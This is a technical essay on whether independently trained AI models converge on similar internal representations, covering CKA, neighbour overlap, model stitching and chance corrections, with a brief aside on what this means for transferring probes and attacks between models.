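# Do Similar Representations in Different AI Models Point to One Best Solution? The Evidence, and What Follows for Transfer and Safety

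## The claim and the background it needs

A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Two networks with different designs, trained separately, generally produce different numbers for the same photograph, but researchers often find a common pattern in the lists. If one network produces similar lists for two pictures of dogs and a very different list for a picture of a lorry, the other tends to do so too. Some of this agreement appears even between a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text, when researchers give the first network pictures and the second captions of those pictures.

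One explanation for the similarity is that there is a best way to represent the inputs for a task, and capable networks approach it whatever their design. If so, much of what people learn about one model should hold for others, including models not yet built. The similarity could also arise because many large models learn from overlapping data and share parts of their design. Some terminology is needed to distinguish these explanations.

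### Networks and training

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Each position in a layer's list is a unit, or neuron, and the unit's value for a given input is its activation. Together, a layer's activations form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. This activation vector is the model's representation of the input at that layer. If $f_\ell$ stands for what layer $\ell$ computes, the representation of input $x$ builds up step by step:

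$$h_0(x) = x, \qquad h_\ell(x) = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}(x)).$$

Many papers call a representation an "embedding", especially when the vector itself is the product, as in search engines that compare documents by their vectors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the usual example of a network trained to classify images from raw pixels. The network's early layers may come to detect edges, while later layers respond to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene.

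The architecture of a network is its design, meaning the kinds of layers, their sizes and how they connect. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image; a transformer, the design behind most current language models, lets each position in a text draw on other positions. The architecture fixes how many weights (the multipliers in those sums) the network has, and training sets their values. Training needs data and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. An algorithm changes the weights $\theta$ in many small steps so as to lower the average loss over the training data:

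$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The loss defines the training objective. In supervised training, the target $y_i$ is a label that someone attached to the input, such as "cat". In self-supervised training, the target comes from the data itself, such as the next word of a text or a hidden patch of an image. A loss on the output, like the one above, does not directly constrain the layers in between. Two networks could in principle reach the same low loss with quite different internals, so agreement between their internals needs explaining.

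Weights start from random values, called the random initialisation, so even two runs of the same recipe end with different weights. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes how this affects word embeddings. If the same algorithm is trained twice on the same data, the vector for "cat" will point in different directions in the two results, but its relations to all the other vectors will stay much the same. This is partly because reordering the units of a layer, and their outgoing weights to match, leaves the function the network computes exactly the same. A layer of 96 units has about 10<sup>150</sup> such orderings. Comparing two networks number by number therefore doesn't work, so researchers compare the relations among inputs or fit a simple map from one network's vectors to the other's.

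Large models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining is the long first stage on broad data. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on narrower data, to fit the model to a job or to teach it to refuse certain requests. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a starting point, so their similarity is weak evidence about whether independent training leads to similar representations.

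### Where the idea came from

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) attached the early layers of one vision network to the late layers of another and trained only a simple linear layer at the join, a method called model stitching. On its own, the receiving network, AlexNet, misclassified 43% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing its first layer with the first layer of a network trained on pictures of places left the error at 43%. Replacing its first five layers in the same way raised the error to 65%, which is still far better than guessing among a thousand categories. Without a fitted layer at the join, the error exceeded 99%, so the networks held compatible information but encoded it in different coordinates.

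A year later, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) gave the question a name and compared networks unit by unit. The researchers trained four networks of the same architecture on the same images from different random initialisations, and all four reached almost identical accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated with it best. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5, and this rose to 92% in the fourth layer. Some of the mismatch arose because the method compared only single units. In the first layer, a weighted sum of about five units, on average, could predict a unit in the other network fairly well, which suggests that small groups of units represent the same information but divide it differently among themselves. This method did badly on the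 deeper layers, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The early evidence was therefore mixed even for networks that differed only in their random initialisation.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, contrasted two extreme scenarios. Every good network has its own incompatible internal representations in the "snowflakes" scenario, while all successful networks learn roughly the same ones in the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families. If the second scenario is right, they predicted, parts of one good network should work inside another, and parts of a better network should improve a worse one. Both predictions held in their experiments. Stitching together a network trained with labels and a self-supervised one added at most about 5 percentage points of error, whichever layer they were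 joined at. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

These experiments used only vision models and mostly joined networks of the same architecture. Successful stitching may also be weaker evidence of similar representations than it seems. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small networks could be stitched with high accuracy even when the layer supplying the vectors was much deeper in its network than the layer it replaced. They suspect that the fitted map sometimes produces a different representation that happens to give similar results.

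*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made the idea widely known. It proposed that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". On this view, a photograph and a caption are two projections of the same event in the world, and a model that learns enough from either kind of projection will recover the statistics of the events behind them. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things, which correspond to the training data. As evidence, the paper reported that stronger vision models have representations more similar to one another, and that stronger language models have representations more similar to those of vision models.

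### Three claims that travel together

It is easy to slide from the observation in this literature to its most ambitious interpretation, because the same word, "convergence", covers both. There are at least three claims here:

- Models are similar: separately trained networks represent the same inputs in similar ways.
- They are similar because the task has one best representation, which good models approach.
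- That representation mirrors reality, so that agreement between models is a sign of truth.

The first claim is an observation, and measurement can settle it once people agree on what to measure. The second is a causal explanation that includes a mathematical claim, and the first could be true without it. Networks might have similar representations because their builders copy one another's designs, or because they all train on the same web pages, even if a dozen equally good representations were available. The third claim goes further still, since a representation could be the single best one for predicting human text and still reflect the errors and inventions in that text. Ramidi and Scharp give the example of the word "dragon", whose vector will lie near those for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese even though dragons don't exist.

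Huh and colleagues partly make this distinction. They define their hypothesis as the Anna Karenina scenario with the further condition that the shared representation reflects a statistical model of the underlying reality. Landau and Keren distinguish a modest reading, in which AI models come to share a representation of the statistics that generate their data, from a strong reading, in which they recover the structure of reality itself. They think the evidence so far fits a claim weaker than the strong reading, namely that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

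Ramidi and Scharp divide the claim more finely, into five theses: models share a structure, the shared structure is growing, it is accurate, its accuracy is increasing, and it captures the fundamental level of reality. The other four depend on the first, and the last also requires accuracy but not growth. They say Huh and colleagues defend all five without separating them. Ramidi and Scharp themselves accept only the first and reject the last. None of the five is about why models share a structure. The list therefore omits the claim that there is one best representation, which people rely on most when they reason from current models to future ones.

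### The argument in five premises

Written out, the case for one best representation runs like this:

1. Separately trained models represent the same inputs alike, in a sense that matters.
2. This likeness grows as models become more capable.
3. A task has one best representation, apart from differences that do not matter.
4. Training finds that representation, or comes close to it.
5. No rival cause explains the likeness as well.

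The argument infers, as the best explanation, that capable models are alike because they are approaching the same optimum. Premises 1 and 2 describe what needs explaining, and premises 3 and 4 together supply a mechanism that would produce it. Both 3 and 4 are needed. If there are many optima, training can succeed perfectly and still leave each model at a different one. If there is a single optimum but training misses it, models can get stuck in different places. Premise 5 is needed because the mechanism could be coherent without being what made actual models alike.

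Much of the trouble with premise 1 comes from the words "in a sense that matters". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis has no definite truth value until someone specifies which differences between two representations to ignore. Almost any two representations count as the same on a finite set of inputs if too many differences are ignored, while models of different sizes could hardly ever agree if too few are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, narrowed the claim to convergence on which inputs are neighbours, which they called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods, though agreement on distances is much weaker. Shi, Han and colleagues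 (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the 2024 claim amounts to agreement on all distances while its evidence concerns only neighbours, and that global convergence is still an open question.

Premise 2 is needed because a fixed amount of similarity would be weak evidence. Edge detectors in early layers, for example, might appear in any vision network, good or mediocre. If models are moving towards an optimum, better models should agree more. But agreement could rise with quality and still level off well before the representations become identical.

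Huh and colleagues offer three mechanisms to support premises 3 and 4. The multitask scaling hypothesis is that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that can serve all the tasks. This only partly supports premise 3, because a shrinking set of solutions need not shrink to one. The capacity hypothesis is that larger models can express more functions and so are more likely to include the optimum among them and to find it. This is relevant to premise 4, but it assumes that an optimal representation exists, so it cannot also be evidence for premise 3. The simplicity bias hypothesis is that, although many internal arrangements can fit the same data, networks favour simple ones, and larger networks favour them more strongly. If so, they should settle on the same few.

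On premise 5, Huh and colleagues themselves name some competing explanations. Researchers often want systems that reason as humans do, and they favour designs that suit the available hardware. Either preference could make models more alike even if the task did not.

### What is said to follow

Huh and colleagues infer that a simple function should translate between two matching representations, and that pictures should help in training language models and text in training vision models. They also expect larger models to make fewer false statements and to exaggerate the biases in their data less, provided the data are a sufficiently full and varied record of the world.

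Similar representations could save safety researchers work. Suppose researchers find the direction in one model's activation space that marks a request as harmful, and build a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) to detect it. If other models represent requests in the same way, the probe should transfer to them with little adjustment, and we could learn something about the next model by studying one carefully. Attackers could benefit too. They could make an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, on a model they own and then use it on one they don't. They could do the same with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. There is also a privacy risk. Ramidi and Scharp report on a method, vec2vec, that translates text embeddings from one model's space into another's without the original texts or the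 model that produced the embeddings, and the translated vectors still allow partial reconstruction of the text.

Not all of these consequences depend on the whole argument. Moving a probe between two existing models requires only that the two be alike in the relevant respect, which researchers can check directly without knowing the cause. Forecasts about future models depend on premises 3 to 5, because a similarity that comes from shared data may disappear when the data change. The hope that models will make fewer false statements depends on those premises and the claim about reality. Predicting behaviour is also difficult because similar representations do not guarantee similar outputs. Two models might encode a request for malware in the same way, but one might refuse and the other comply because fine-tuning changed what the later layers do with the encoding.

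## What it means for two representations to be the same

Suppose we show two networks the same thousand photographs and record one layer of each. The result is two tables of numbers, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit. The tables can differ even if the networks always give the same answers, so "alike" in the first premise of the argument has to mean something looser than having identical numbers.

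### Why raw activations cannot be compared

The layer after the recorded one computes $\sigma(XW + \beta)$, where $W$ holds its weights, $\beta$ is a list of constants and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that multiplying $X$ by any invertible matrix $A$, and the weights by its inverse, changes nothing further on:

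$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW.$$

If $A$ only swaps columns, it reorders the units. If $A$ is orthogonal, meaning that $A^\top A = I$, it rotates or reflects the whole space. Other invertible matrices also stretch the space in some directions and squash it in others. The next layer can undo all of these transformations, so you can't tell from the outputs which version a network uses. In the simple linear networks that Shi and colleagues analyse, all the best solutions differ only by such a transformation.

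Any comparison of representations must first decide which differences to ignore. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, formalize this by choosing a group of transformations and counting two representations as equivalent if some transformation in the group turns one into the other. The right group depends on the purpose. Rotation is usually harmless, but in some word embeddings individual axes have meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", which a rotation would destroy.

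Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not ignore all invertible linear maps, even though the next layer can undo any of them. The first of their two reasons is that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs in the test, a linear map can turn almost any table of activations into almost any other. A measure that ignores linear maps therefore gives every such pair the same score. This would happen, for example, with a thousand photographs and a layer of two thousand units.

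Their other reason is that stretching a network's inputs along some directions changes what it learns, because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. They also found that networks trained from different random initialisations had similar directions of greatest variation. They concluded that a similarity measure should ignore rotation and uniform scaling but not every linear map.

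### Six grades of sameness

From strict to loose, the candidates are:

1. **Same vectors.** The two tables match number for number.
2. **Same up to rotation.** A rotation or reflection turns one set of vectors into the other, so all distances and angles agree.
3. **Same up to an invertible linear map.** The map may also stretch and tilt the space, as long as it loses nothing.
4. **Same order of distances.** If one model puts the cat closer to the dog than the lorry is to the bus, so does the other, though the distances themselves may differ.
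5. **Same nearest neighbours.** For each input, the same $k$ other inputs lie closest.
6. **Same coarse clusters.** The inputs fall into the same groups, however each model arranges them within a group.

The grades split into two branches after grade 2. Grade 1 implies grade 2 because identical vectors are the same up to rotation. Grade 2 implies grade 3 because a rotation is a linear map, and it implies grade 4 because a rotation preserves every distance. For the rest of the grade 4 branch, Shi and colleagues prove that the order of all distances determines the neighbours, and that the neighbours determine the clusters if a cluster means a connected group in the graph that links each input to its nearest neighbours. None of these implications holds in reverse.

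Grade 3 implies neither grade 4 nor grade 5. For example, if three inputs are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of the first is the second, one unit away. Tripling the horizontal coordinates moves the second input three units away, so the third, still two units away, becomes the nearest. This loses no information, and one linear layer could reverse it.

For their linear networks, Shi and colleagues give a sufficient condition for an input to keep the same set of nearest neighbours when the map stretches distances. The first of two ratios is the squared distance to the nearest input outside the set divided by the squared distance to the farthest input inside it. The second is the largest factor by which the map can stretch squared distances divided by the smallest. The set stays the same if the first ratio exceeds the second. With ten neighbours and data of moderate dimension,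 the first ratio is typically only a few per cent above one, so the guarantee covers typical inputs only when the stretching is almost uniform.

### The kernel, CKA and neighbour overlap

Real networks rarely meet any of these grades exactly, so researchers use scores. Most of the scores start from the kernel, the table of inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs:

$$K_{ij} = \langle h(x_i), h(x_j) \rangle, \qquad \text{or} \qquad K = XX^\top.$$

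An inner product multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results, so it is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. The kernel has one row and one column per input, regardless of how many units the layer has, so we can compare networks of different widths. We can also compare different kinds of data, as Huh and colleagues do by computing one kernel from photographs and the other from their captions. The kernel stays the same when the representation's units are reordered or the representation is rotated or reflected, because $XQ(XQ)^\top = XX^\top$ for any orthogonal $Q$. It also fixes every distance, since the squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$, so these are the only changes it ignores.

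Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares two kernels after centring, which means subtracting from each unit its average over the inputs. With $\bar K^A$ and $\bar K^B$ for the centred kernels of models A and B,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K^A_{ij}\,\bar K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \big(\bar K^A_{ij}\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \big(\bar K^B_{ij}\big)^2}}.$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two models' centred kernels, with each kernel treated as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 when one centred kernel is a multiple of the other, and 0 when no unit in one model correlates with any unit in the other. It stays the same if all of a model's vectors are rotated, scaled by the same factor or shifted together.

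CKA is sensitive to stretching. If one model has two uncorrelated features that vary equally, and another has the same features but with one multiplied by ten, their CKA is about 0.71, even though a linear map converts either representation exactly into the other. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports CKA between 0.595 and 0.881 for independently trained models and takes this as a sign of substantial shared linear structure. Scores in this range can't show how well a linear map would do, though the paper's interpretation may well be right. Bansal and colleagues also point out that appending a thousand random, useless units to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, even though it still contains everything it did before.

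Neighbour overlap discards much more. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in model A. Over $n$ inputs, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k},$$

the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. It ignores all actual distances, the order of the neighbours within the set, and everything about inputs outside it. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours among about a thousand inputs. They chose this measure after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, on the ground that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical. The reason is sensible, but it means they settled on a looser grade of sameness after seeing what a stricter one gave. Neither score falls to zero for unrelated models, so raw values also need a chance level to compare them with.

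### Six inputs on a line

A small example shows how far the two scores can diverge. Each of three models has a single unit, so it places six inputs on a line:

| Input | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Model B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 101 | 103 | 100 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Compare A with B first. With one unit per model, linear CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two rows. Both rows contain the same six numbers and have a mean of 51.33. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 15,009.3 in each row, and the products of A's deviations with B's add up to 14,995.3. So

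$$\mathrm{CKA} = \left(\frac{14{,}995.3}{15{,}009.3}\right)^2 \approx 0.998.$$

We can also compare each input's nearest neighbour in the two models. In model A, the inputs nearest to a, b and c are b, a and b, respectively. In model B, they are c, a and a, so only b keeps its neighbour. Among d, e and f, only e keeps its neighbour. The models therefore agree on the nearest neighbour for one input in three, compared with one in five expected by chance.

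The two models share the division into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} but little of the arrangement inside each group. This disagreement barely affects CKA because the gap between the groups accounts for 15,000 of the 15,009.3 units of squared deviation. Neighbour overlap with $k = 1$ depends only on the arrangement inside the groups, which accounts for the small remainder. With $k = 2$, each input's neighbours are the other two members of its group, so the overlap rises to 1. The choice of $k$ therefore determines how fine a structure the score measures.

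Model C has the same spacing as A within each group but a much smaller gap between the groups. The order of all distances is the same in A and C, so each point has the same $k$ nearest neighbours in both, for every $k$. Yet their CKA is only about 0.90. A is therefore more similar to B than to C by CKA, but more similar to C by nearest neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues argue that global convergence implies local convergence, because matching the full geometry preserves neighbourhoods. This is true for an exact match, since a CKA of exactly 1 means that distances in the two representations are proportional, so each point has the same neighbours in both. But a CKA of 0.998 doesn't guarantee that the neighbours match. How close to 1 the CKA must be depends on how small the distances between neighbours are compared with the overall spread of the data.

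### Stitching as a test by use

Another approach is to try using one model's representation inside the other. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) puts the question as "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?" Model stitching answers this by experiment. Write $A_{\le i}$ for the layers of the source network up to layer $i$, $B_{>j}$ for the layers of the receiving network after layer $j$, and $\mathcal S$ for the family of maps allowed at the join. The stitching penalty is

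$$\min_{s \in \mathcal S} L\big(B_{>j} \circ s \circ A_{\le i}\big) - L(B),$$

the extra loss of the best stitched network compared with the receiver on its own. The two halves stay frozen while the map $s$ trains.

The family $\mathcal S$ sets the grade of sameness being tested. If it contains only reorderings, the test ignores only differences in order, and if it contains all linear maps, the test ignores any linear remapping. Bansal and colleagues keep the family simple because a powerful map could learn the task by itself. As a check, they used a network with random weights as the source and found a high penalty, especially in deeper layers. When they also retrained the receiver's own layers, the test could fail to distinguish a trained source from a random one.

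Stitching has advantages over CKA. The penalty is measured in familiar units, such as percentage points of error, and useless extra dimensions do no harm because the map can discard them. The result can also depend on direction, since stitching A into B may work well even when stitching B into A does not. For this reason, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) requires a good map both ways before it counts two representations as equivalent for a task. Each must then contain all the information about the answer that the other contains. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that agreement between kernels bounds the error after stitching, so good stitching can be inferred from similar kernels. The bound does not support the reverse inference.

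Going from good stitching back to similar representations is in fact risky, even when the map is linear apart from a constant shift. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten networks of each of two kinds, a convolutional network and a small image transformer, to sort small photographs into ten categories. Then they stitched networks to themselves. Any sound measure should find each layer most similar to itself, and CKA did so every time. Stitching with a map trained on the task did so in 64% of cases for the convolutional networks and 24% for the transformers. Between separately trained convolutional networks, it picked out the corresponding layer 35% of the time, against 96% for CKA. (On the transformers every method did badly on this second test, with CKA at 35%.)

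Balogh and Jelasity argue that training the map to lower the loss leads it to produce activations that the receiver never produces itself, and that the receiver happens to give the right answer from them. This would explain why Hernandez and colleagues could stitch layers that were far apart in depth.

The six inputs show how this can happen. Suppose the later part of model B outputs "yes" for any value between 2 and 50. In B's own representation, only input b, at 3, falls in that range. The map that best reproduces B's values from A's is almost the identity, so it leaves b near 1 and c near 3, and the stitched network wrongly outputs "yes" for c and "no" for b. But a map trained on the answers can multiply A's values by 40, which puts a at 0, b at 40, c at 120, and the rest at 4,000 or above. All six answers are then right and the penalty is zero, even though model B never produces a value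 like 40 or 4,000 and the two models still differ in which inputs are next to each other.

Balogh and Jelasity's remedy is direct matching, which fits the map to reproduce the receiver's own activations without using the task. When they scored layers by how closely the map reproduced those activations, they found the same layer every time within a network and the corresponding layer 92.5% of the time between convolutional networks.

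Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, pushed the objection further. They stitched models trained for entirely different tasks on different kinds of data into image classifiers, and even clustered random noise could be stitched in successfully. This may be because a late layer in a classifier needs little more than the category. If the source puts the members of each category in one clump, the map only has to move each clump to a region that the receiver labels correctly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) traces the problem to what each model ignores in its inputs. A model that relies on shape and another that relies on texture could be compatible on ordinary photographs, and the standard test would not reveal the difference.

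*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large vision models with very different training data and objectives can be stitched together reliably if the map between them is trained appropriately. But success is mainly evidence that the source model retains the information the task needs in a form the map can extract. It is much stronger evidence of a shared representation when the map also reproduces the receiving model's normal activations and an untrained source model fails the same test.

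### Similar inside, similar outside

Everything so far concerns representational similarity, which is how far two models agree on the relations among the same inputs. Functional similarity is how closely their outputs match for the same inputs, regardless of their internal representations. Some papers also describe successful stitching as functional similarity, but a stitched network can reach the receiver's accuracy while making different mistakes. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of equal outputs, since two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs.

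Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. However, two models can agree on every output and still have dissimilar representations. They add that high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unusual inputs tend to bring out differences. A high representational similarity score also need not mean similar outputs, because the measure may ignore a difference that the later layers use. For example, models A and B above have a CKA of 0.998, and they would give the same answers to "is the value above 50?" but different answers to "is the value above 2?"

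### Which grade each use needs

Reusing a component, such as putting model B's late layers on top of model A's early ones, is safe if the two representations are the same up to a linear map that the join can learn, because the late layers then receive what they received in training. A weaker match can be enough for a single task, since the map only has to match the part of the space that affects the loss, as Bansal and colleagues note. But the component may then fail on a different task that uses the rest of the space.

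Moving a direction in activation space also needs grade 3, at least for the part of the space that contains the direction. Suppose $h_B(x) = h_A(x)M$ for an invertible matrix $M$. A vector $v$ that someone adds to A's activations to change its behaviour becomes $vM$ in model B. A probe that reads A's activations with weights $w$ becomes $M^{-1}w$, because

$$h_A(x)\,w = h_B(x)\,M^{-1}w.$$

These two rules are the same if $M$ is a rotation, but if $M$ stretches the space, moving a probe by the rule for added vectors gives a different probe. *Ventriloquist LLMs* describes earlier work that transferred features between language models of different sizes through linear maps of this kind. Models A and C agree on every neighbour, yet no linear map, even with a constant shift, turns one exactly into the other, so shared neighbours do not guarantee that such a map exists. High neighbour overlap is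 therefore a reason to try fitting a map, which then has to be tested on new inputs.

Using one model to predict another's output requires functional similarity, meaning similar outputs on the inputs in question. Similarity between representations at an intermediate layer, however close, is not enough, because later layers can turn even identical vectors into different outputs. A model with quite different internals can still be a good predictor if its outputs have matched the other model's on inputs of the same kind.

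## Whether representations grow more alike as models improve

The argument for one best representation starts from the observations that separately trained models have similar representations and that better models' representations are more similar. Huh and colleagues offered evidence for both in 2024. Four studies from 2026 re-examined that evidence, largely with the same models and the same 1,024 captioned images, so they disagree mostly about what the similarity scores mean.

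### The 2024 measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. They trained a simple linear classifier on each model's representations for each of the 19 tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a varied set of image classification problems. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the neighbour overlap within each group, using each image's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs of places. Representations were similar among the strong models and varied much more among the weak ones.

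This comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of training data, because the two vary together in the sample. Of the 78 models, 49 are small convolutional networks with the same architecture and objective that differ only in their training images, many of which are synthetic. Another 11 are larger convolutional networks, nine of them trained on synthetic images. The rest are 17 transformers and one network with random weights. The weak groups therefore probably contain many networks that were never trained on natural photographs, while the strong groups contain networks trained on broadly similar photographs.

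The better-known experiment compared 12 language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with 17 vision transformers. Each vision model received 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, and each language model received the captions. Huh and colleagues averaged the vectors for the words in each caption to get one vector per caption. For every pair of models, they computed the neighbour overlap between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and kept the highest value.

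The overlap rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted web text, and better vision models also had higher overlap. Language models that overlapped more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. CLIP models overlapped most with language models, which is less surprising because CLIP models learn from pictures and captions together. Even the highest overlap was only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1.

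### What an overlap of 0.16 means

Suppose two models have nothing in common. Model A's ten nearest neighbours of an input are ten of the 1,023 other inputs. Each of model B's ten then has a chance of 10 in 1,023 of being among them, so the expected overlap is

$$\frac{k}{n-1} = \frac{10}{1023} \approx 0.01.$$

A score of 0.16 means the two models share an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Gröger and colleagues tested all 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, and every pair scored higher than it would with randomly matched pictures and captions, so models trained only on text do have something in common with models trained only on pictures.

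But on average, 8.4 of the ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether this gap is noise or a sign of major differences. Part of it may come from the captions, which leave out much of what a picture contains. To test this, the researchers had a language model shorten long image descriptions to various lengths, and found that the overlap rose with the length of the description.

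*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 0.35 and 0.62 for pairs of models that handle the same kind of data, either two language models or two vision models, on test sets of a million or more items. Some of those pairs came from one model family, so part of their agreement comes from being built in similar ways. Even so, 0.16 is low by comparison, especially since it comes from a much smaller test set, where high scores are easier to reach.

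The test set also has only 1,024 items, so an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% and may resemble it only loosely. If a random sample of Wikipedia pictures includes a dozen birds, two models can agree on a bird's neighbours just by recognising that the picture and the caption are about birds.

### Why wide and deep networks score high by chance

Similarity by chance would be a minor nuisance if it were the same for all models. For CKA it isn't. Up to a constant, the numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one model and every unit in the other. Suppose each model has $d$ units that produce independent noise with equal variance. The true covariances are all zero, but over $n$ inputs each one comes out slightly off, with an average square of $1/(n-1)$. There are $d^2$ of them, so the numerator averages about $d^2/n$. For the same noise the denominator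 is about $d + d^2/n$, which gives a chance level of roughly

$$\frac{d^2/n}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, two noise models of 192 units each would score about 0.16, and two of 8,192 units each would score about 0.89. The models that Gröger and colleagues compared ranged roughly between these widths. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which lowers their effective number of dimensions and therefore the chance level.

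In a very wide noise representation, all inputs are about equally far apart, so any two such representations have nearly the same table of inner products after centring. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple model where two representations share part of their signal, CKA also approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, however weak the shared part is. When they compared vision transformers that differed only in width within each family, the correction each pair needed rose with the pair's total width (correlation 0.88).

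Neighbour overlap largely escapes this problem because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, does not involve the width.

Depth inflates both measures when researchers keep the best score over all pairs of layers, because more pairs give more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 24-layer and an 80-layer model have 1,920. The effect grows slowly, at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, but in simulations with pure noise, the best CKA was still clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Since stronger models tend to be wider and deeper, the effects of width and depth could make CKA rise without any real convergence.

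### The shuffling correction

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level directly for each pair of models:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $s$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all of the model's layers.
3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times. Put the real score in with the shuffled ones and find the threshold $\tau$ that about 95% of the values do not exceed.
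5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 hardly changes, becoming about 0.14. Shuffling keeps each model's widths, layers and distribution of activations and breaks only the matching of inputs between the models, so it works without a separate formula for each measure. On simulated noise, the corrected scores stayed at zero, and for CKA they closely matched a correction that other researchers had derived mathematically.

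Gröger and colleagues then repeated the 2024 comparison on all 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language model's capability and the similarity score:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with its bias removed by formula | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
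| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of pairs, because the correction is expensive to compute for that measure.

The correction weakens the evidence that CKA grows with capability, but not the evidence that models are alike, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Both kinds of measure therefore support premise 1, but only neighbour overlap clearly supports premise 2.

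Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that is sensitive only to the exact distances between very close inputs. Its raw scores were near 1, but after correction they fell to about zero, and for most pairs of models they were indistinguishable from chance. The models matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how close those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues based their Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis on this result, naming it for Aristotle's interest in relations, as opposed to Plato's ideal forms. Comparing language models with video models gave the same pattern, although the overlap in neighbours rose with language skill only for the two largest video models.

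### Whether the correction removes too much

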